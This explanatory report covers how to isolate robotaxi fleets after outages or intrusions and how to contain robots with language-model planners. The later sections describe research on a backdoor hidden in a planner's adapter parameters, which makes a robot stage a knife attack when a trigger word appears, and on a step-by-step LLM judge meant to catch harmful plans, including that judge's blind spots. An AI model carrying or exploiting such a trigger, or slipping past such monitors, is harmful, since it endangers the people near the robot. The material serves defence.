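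On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Without those details, other companies can't check their own fleets for the same weakness.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters could not immediately verify. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the freeze prevented all operators from adding cars or expanding to new cities. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun granting permission again by 23 July. Apollo Go's cars returned to three outlying districts of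 Wuhan in early August.

A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the problem more directly. According to iFeng, it requires a driverless car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the final version keeps this rule, a regulator could test whether a car complies by disconnecting it in traffic on a closed track.

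### How many cars each outage affected

Reports of the two outages give figures that look contradictory, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent time in San Francisco's blackout area |
| About 1,000 | Waymo cars in San Francisco |
| About 3,000 | Waymo's whole fleet |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in San Francisco |
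| 80 to 100, or at least 100 | Apollo Go cars that stopped in Wuhan |
| About 1,000 | Apollo Go cars in Wuhan |

SFCTA and KQED both reported that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco, but some cars stopped more than once, so the number of separate cars may be lower. In Wuhan, iFeng put the number of stalled robotaxis at 80 to 100, while a traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026) said it was at least 100.

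Based on the Wuhan fleet size in Smy (2026), about a tenth of Apollo Go's cars in the city stopped in the road. One might expect more if every car had lost contact with its servers. Many cars may have been parked at that hour, the failure may have reached only some of them, or the count of stopped cars may be too low.

### Stopping, pulling over or finishing the trip

When a driverless car can't continue driving, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, the robotaxi's version of a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Most robotaxis are level 4 cars, which have to reach this condition without a human driver.

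The definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't clearly rule out stopping in a traffic lane. Smith has spent four years trying to add a minimum requirement. He thinks a car should arguably count as level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. By that test, many of the stops in San Francisco and Wuhan would not qualify as a minimal risk condition.

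A car that loses its link has three main options, and the choice between them matters for isolation. The figures below assume the car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour with ten minutes of its trip left.

| Response | How long the car keeps moving | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | About 6 seconds (46 metres) with moderate braking | Rear-end collisions and blocked roads |
| Pull over | Perhaps a minute or two, or longer on an elevated road | It may find no free space |
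| Finish the trip | 10 minutes (10 kilometres) | Suspect software drives for longer, and the car may get stuck without advice |

Stopping in the lane makes sense if the car can no longer sense its surroundings properly or is already driving dangerously. If the car has only lost its link, pulling over is usually better because its sensors and brakes still work. Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. Finishing the trip inconveniences the passenger least and is reasonable during a brief dropout. During a suspected intrusion, however, finishing the trip leaves a possibly compromised car in traffic for ten minutes, and nobody can send it a stop command.

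US companies told Markey that their vehicles already do something like this. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Nuro's "automatically come to a safe state" after a total loss of connection. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck pulling off the freeway if a remote specialist doesn't respond. These are design descriptions, not results from cutting a whole fleet's links at once.

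### One order, a hundred hazards

A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance that one tow truck can clear. Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous when a single command stops 100 cars, because they all need help from the same few people. If ten crews each took 30 minutes to reach and move a car, they would need five hours to clear all 100. If 80 of the cars pulled over by themselves, the crews could clear the other 20 in an hour.

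Traffic would probably slow the crews further, since the stationary cars block the roads the tow trucks need. Passengers also call the support line at the same time as police and dispatchers. In San Francisco, the backlog delayed both the advice to cars and the hotline, so people trying to report a blocked ambulance had to wait too. Separate staff for emergency calls would help, and so would telling firefighters in advance how to move a disconnected car by hand. Normally, firefighters may have to ask the company to release control of the car, which it might be unable to do after cutting the link.

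Remote agents may not be able to clear stopped cars. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the tool needs the network link that isolation removes. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

San Francisco wants state regulators to require joint exercises, emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and data on the number, length and location of stops. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, thinks regulators should also set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful drill would disconnect 20 cars at once and time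 how long it takes to get the last one off the road.

### Isolating in waves

Waymo cleared San Francisco's streets by telling its cars to pull over and park, then calling them back to their depots in waves. A company that needed to isolate its fleet could do much the same, cutting each car's link only after it parked. The size of each wave would depend on the number of free parking spaces and crews.

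Isolating cars slowly gives an intruder time to take over more of them. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and an intruder takes over two a minute. If the company isolates four healthy cars a minute, it needs 133 minutes to finish, and by then the intruder has 267 cars, a third of the fleet. At 20 cars a minute, it finishes in 36 minutes and the intruder has 73 cars. In general, an intruder who takes c cars a minute while the company isolates i cars a minute ends up with c/(c + i) of the fleet.

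Isolating cars in waves works even less well against an attack that spreads from car to car, since the number of compromised cars can keep doubling while the company waits. If the intruder controls the server that commands the whole fleet, every car is exposed from the start. The company should cut that server off at once and rely on the cars to pull over by themselves. If they are likely to stop on elevated roads instead, the company has to weigh the harm from those stops against what the intruder might do.

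The best way to group cars for isolation depends on the cause of the incident. Grouping by area suits a local problem, such as a blackout or a failed mobile network, and can keep the streets around hospitals clear. A software flaw can affect cars in any district, so it is better to group them by software version and isolate the vulnerable ones first.

Within each group, the company can start with cars that are parked or charging, because cutting them off doesn't block any roads. It can stop taking bookings at the same time, so that fewer cars have passengers when they are cut off. Empty cars on ordinary streets could follow, then cars with passengers, while any cars on elevated roads drive to the next exit. As in the graduated plans for industrial sites, managers should agree on the triggers beforehand. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of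 the service.

A deadline would stop the waves from dragging on. The company might allow 15 minutes for an orderly withdrawal and then cut every remaining link, or cut them sooner if cars stop obeying the order to pull over. If it had 800 cars on the road and parked 90% of them in time, 80 would still be moving when it cut the links, nearly as many as stopped in Wuhan.

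## Robots that can do harm without a network

A robotaxi that has lost its link can pull over because its own driving software still works. But if the onboard software is faulty or hostile, cutting the link leaves that software in control of the robot. Researchers at Binghamton University built a robot with this problem. Its planner worked normally until an order contained a particular word, then sent a knife towards a toy hand.

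### A planner with a hidden trigger

Some newer robots use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an order such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. A general model knows little about a particular robot's job, so developers often train a small set of extra parameters to adapt it. In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in those extra parameters. A backdoor is a concealed rule that changes a model's output when a trigger appears. They did not change the main model, so inspecting it would not have revealed the backdoor.

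The researchers assumed the attacker could supply the training data or tamper with training, but could not touch the robot or the main model. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) reports that Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use a third party's.

The team tried the attack on seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They trained the planners on 5,000 examples of household tasks and tested them on VirtualHome, a collection of 2,821 activities for a simulated home. When an order contained a trigger, the plans included 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps the researchers had chosen. Without a trigger, the plans were 99.4% to 100% free of those steps.

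The first score counts individual steps rather than complete plans, so a plan to find and pick up a knife but not use it would still score two-thirds. But if the harmful sequence has three steps and 97.3% of all steps appear, at least 92% of the plans must contain the whole sequence.

An owner would be unlikely to notice the backdoor in everyday use. The researchers ran the planners' output for six ordinary tasks in the simulator, with roughly 65 to 128 samples per task. Across five models, the average success rate ranged from 37.4% to 68.8% without the backdoor and from 44.5% to 70.7% with it. Because the planners often fail even without the backdoor, an owner could also mistake strange behaviour for an ordinary failure.

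The team then put the planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base with a camera overhead. Someone ordered it to serve an apple and included a trigger in the order. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. The paper doesn't include the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably.

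A backdoor can also be triggered by accident. In a planner with ten triggers, other words in the same position produced the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of tests. With triggers chosen by an older and cruder method, the figure was 71.6%. A robot with a badly made backdoor could therefore hurt someone with no attacker involved at the time, and its owner might well blame a malfunction.

### Why cutting the link would not have stopped it

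The order includes the trigger. Van Wonderen describes the order as spoken, so it would reach the robot through its microphone. A microphone lets in data just as a radio does, but staff who turn off the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth will probably leave the microphone on. If the planner runs on the robot, the trigger, the plan and the movement are all local, and cutting every network link would not interrupt any of them.

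Al Nahian and colleagues assumed a different arrangement, in which the main model runs on a central server and the robot sends it each order. Cutting the link would stop all new plans, harmful or not. But to stop a harmful plan, staff would have to cut the link before the plan arrived. The plan for the knife had six steps. If each step took ten seconds and staff cut the link after the second step, the robot would still have 40 seconds of instructions to carry out.

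A developer could also move the same planner onto the robot. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which some on-board computers have.

Some backdoors don't need a spoken trigger. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) found in simulation that a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions can activate one.

CISA's general guidance, *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), explains that isolating a device stops an intruder from sending it commands or using it to reach other machines, but that automated actions may continue if they need no live contact with the intruder. Such an action might delete files on a laptop or move a robot's arm.

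CISA wrote this advice for all kinds of connected devices, and parts of it need changing for robots. The only risk it lists is disruption to business operations. It also suggests that responders may freeze a device's running programs and copy its contents for investigators. On a walking robot, freezing them could stop the program that keeps it upright.

### What isolation can and can't prevent

| Problem | Effect of full isolation | What else the operator needs |
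|---|---|---|
| Commands from a remote intruder | Blocks new ones | A way to cancel orders already on the robot |
| Data leaking out | Stops it until someone reconnects the robot | A check for data waiting to be sent |
| Spread to other robots | Blocks it on the channels that staff have cut | A check for short-range radio |
| Data already stolen | None | New passwords and keys |
| A faulty sensor or controller | None | A stop and a repair |
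| Malicious code or a hidden trigger on board | None, unless it relies on a server | A stop, then clean software |
| Dangerous movement | None, unless the robot stops when it loses contact | An emergency stop that bypasses the robot's computer |

Isolation can also make things worse. The operator can no longer stop the robot remotely, and the robot may lose a safety check that runs on a server. Malicious code could also be set to activate when contact is lost.

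Evidence is at risk too. If the robot sends its logs to a server, the server's record ends when staff cut the link. Records of later events exist only on the robot, which may overwrite them or lose them when it powers down. The provider of a cloud planner may still have the orders and plans, but if the planner runs on the robot, the only copy may be there, so staff should save it before they reinstall anything.

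If anyone is within the robot's reach, responders should still stop its movement before cutting the network link. The arm in the knife demonstration, a Universal Robots UR5e, has an emergency button that would work equally well against a hidden trigger, a bad sensor or a remote intruder.

### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

An emergency stop requires someone to notice the danger in time. Many of the same researchers also proposed an automatic check, which could catch a harmful plan before the robot moves. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a second language model as a judge. It works through the plan as follows:

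1. Remove objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the room.
2. Show the judge the next action, the state of the remaining objects and the actions so far.
3. If the judge calls the action malicious, halt.
4. Otherwise, work out how the action would change the room, record the change and go on to the next action.

Keeping a record helps because each step of a harmful plan may look innocent. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated chores, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it. No single step reveals the danger unless the judge knows what is in the cup.

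To test the method, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a set of 91 examples, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models each judged the plans step by step and, for comparison, in a single pass with the full description of the room.

The three strongest judges did no better with the step-by-step method, and they raised more false alarms:

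| Judge | Harmful plans caught, single pass | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Correct alarms, single pass | Correct alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

When these judges saw one action at a time, they were often too strict, flagging a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels, for example. The other three judges caught only 50.7% to 78.7% of harmful plans in a single pass and did substantially better with the step-by-step method. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer judge might do better with either method.

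False alarms would be a serious nuisance in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean it wrongly stopped about 7% of the harmless ones in a single pass and 43% step by step. At those rates, a robot that does 50 jobs a day would stop needlessly about 4 times a day with the single pass and 21 times with the step-by-step method, so the single pass looks like the better choice for a strong judge.

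Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves and report no test on plans from the planner with the hidden trigger. That planner's knife attack would probably be one of the easier attacks to catch, because its harmful steps come one after another. The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, which threw away a container of medicine. This demonstrated the damage such a plan can do but did not show the judge preventing it.

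The method also relies on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. If a faulty camera labels a hand as an apple, an order to cut the apple looks harmless. The judge also has no information about how the arm moves, so it can't detect a fault or malicious code in the motor controls.

Isolation could disable the check. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3-mini, which caught more harmful plans than the other four judges, over the internet. They ran the other four on their own servers. Those four would still work if the robot lost its internet connection, but not if it were fully isolated, unless the developer could run the judge on the robot itself. A robot that uses such a check should therefore not start its next step without a verdict.

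### Where the AI runs

The effect of cutting a link depends heavily on which computer runs the planner.

| Location of the planner | If staff block only the internet | If staff fully isolate the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's cloud | New plans stop, but the robot may finish the current one | New plans stop, but the robot may finish the current one |
| A server in the building | Planning continues | New plans stop, but the robot may finish the current one |
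| The robot itself | Planning continues | Planning continues |

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced robot models that run in the cloud and others that run on the robot itself (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a second model that moves the robot. Developers reach it over the internet, and the developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists a version for robots that stream live sound and video to it. If staff cut the robot's internet connection, it loses its planner.

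Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot and is meant for places with no internet connection. It turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It leaves longer planning to another model, so it isn't a full replacement for ER 2. But a robot that already has an instruction could keep working on it after staff cut every link. As of July 2026, only selected testers had access to the model.

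A developer might well combine the two models, with ER 2 choosing the steps and On-Device 2 carrying them out. According to Parada, ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the on-board model's technical summary, recommends pairing it with a reasoning model like ER 2 to judge whether an action is safe in context. If that reasoning model is in the cloud, cutting the link leaves the robot with the model that moves its arm but without the one that can detect people.

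The same document recommends separate low-level controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, along with hardware safety mechanisms. These can keep working without a network. Anyone buying such a robot should ask which protections remain when it is offline, and test them by disconnecting it in an empty room and pushing a dummy into its path.

Losing a cloud planner halfway through a task can itself be dangerous. A kitchen robot might be holding a pan of hot oil when its instructions stop. Freezing in place is safer than dropping the pan, but someone still has to take the pan away. The developer could store a short routine on the robot for this situation, such as putting down whatever it is holding, moving its arms away and stopping.

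If a robot's planner runs in the cloud, staff can disconnect a compromised planner by cutting one link, but an outage at the provider also leaves the robot without a planner. An on-board planner keeps running during an outage, but cutting the network won't stop it if it contains a backdoor. A designer could get some of both advantages by putting the planner on its own computer inside the robot, with a physical power switch. Staff could then turn off the planner while separate controllers kept the robot balanced or brought it to a stop.

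### Reconnecting a robot after an incident

A robot with a hidden trigger is just as dangerous after a month offline as on the first day. Staff have to replace whatever contains the backdoor before the robot goes back to work, and that may not be the main AI model. In the Binghamton experiment, reinstalling the main model would have left the backdoor in the small set of extra parameters.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) recommends that staff recover an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, by rebuilding everything that can change and persist from clean and separately protected sources. This includes the agent's memory, start-up files, add-ons and settings. He also recommends that they change passwords and keys, then test the system and restore network access in steps, while preventing other agents and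 old backups from putting the bad data back. Matsuoka analyzed software agents and did not test robots, but a robot with a language-model planner stores many of the same things.

A robot also stores maps, sensor calibration, jobs and safety limits. An intruder might have erased a no-go zone from the map or raised the maximum speed, and new software would follow the altered settings. Staff need a copy from before the incident to compare with the current settings.

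Finding a clean source is hard if the backdoor came from the supplier, because every backup since the purchase will contain it. The owner would need the supplier to retrain the affected part on checked data, or would have to use a different planner.

Testing with normal orders won't find a well-made trigger. The accidental activations suggest a better test, which is to add random words to a few hundred orders and read the resulting plans with the motors off. If each order independently had a 2.5% chance of setting off the harmful plan, 200 orders would expose the backdoor with 99.4% probability. But the 2.5% comes from one small model with ten triggers, and a planner with a single trigger might produce the harmful plan far less often. Finding no harmful plans would therefore be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the planner has no backdoor.

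Once the robot has passed its tests, staff can restore its links in order of risk:

1. Let it send telemetry to a monitoring computer, but receive nothing.
2. Allow orders from fleet control, with people out of reach.
3. Restore the cloud services it needs, one at a time.
4. Let it communicate with other robots.

If the robot's planner or safety check runs in the cloud, staff will have to restore that service before the second step. Running the robot normally for a day at each stage would give problems some time to appear, and if a problem did appear, staff would know which link they had just restored.

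In a fleet, one robot should go through all the stages before the rest begin. CISA also advises returning devices to service in phases and continuing to monitor them for malicious activity. For a robot, this monitoring should cover its movements as well as its network traffic, because a hidden trigger may produce no unusual traffic.
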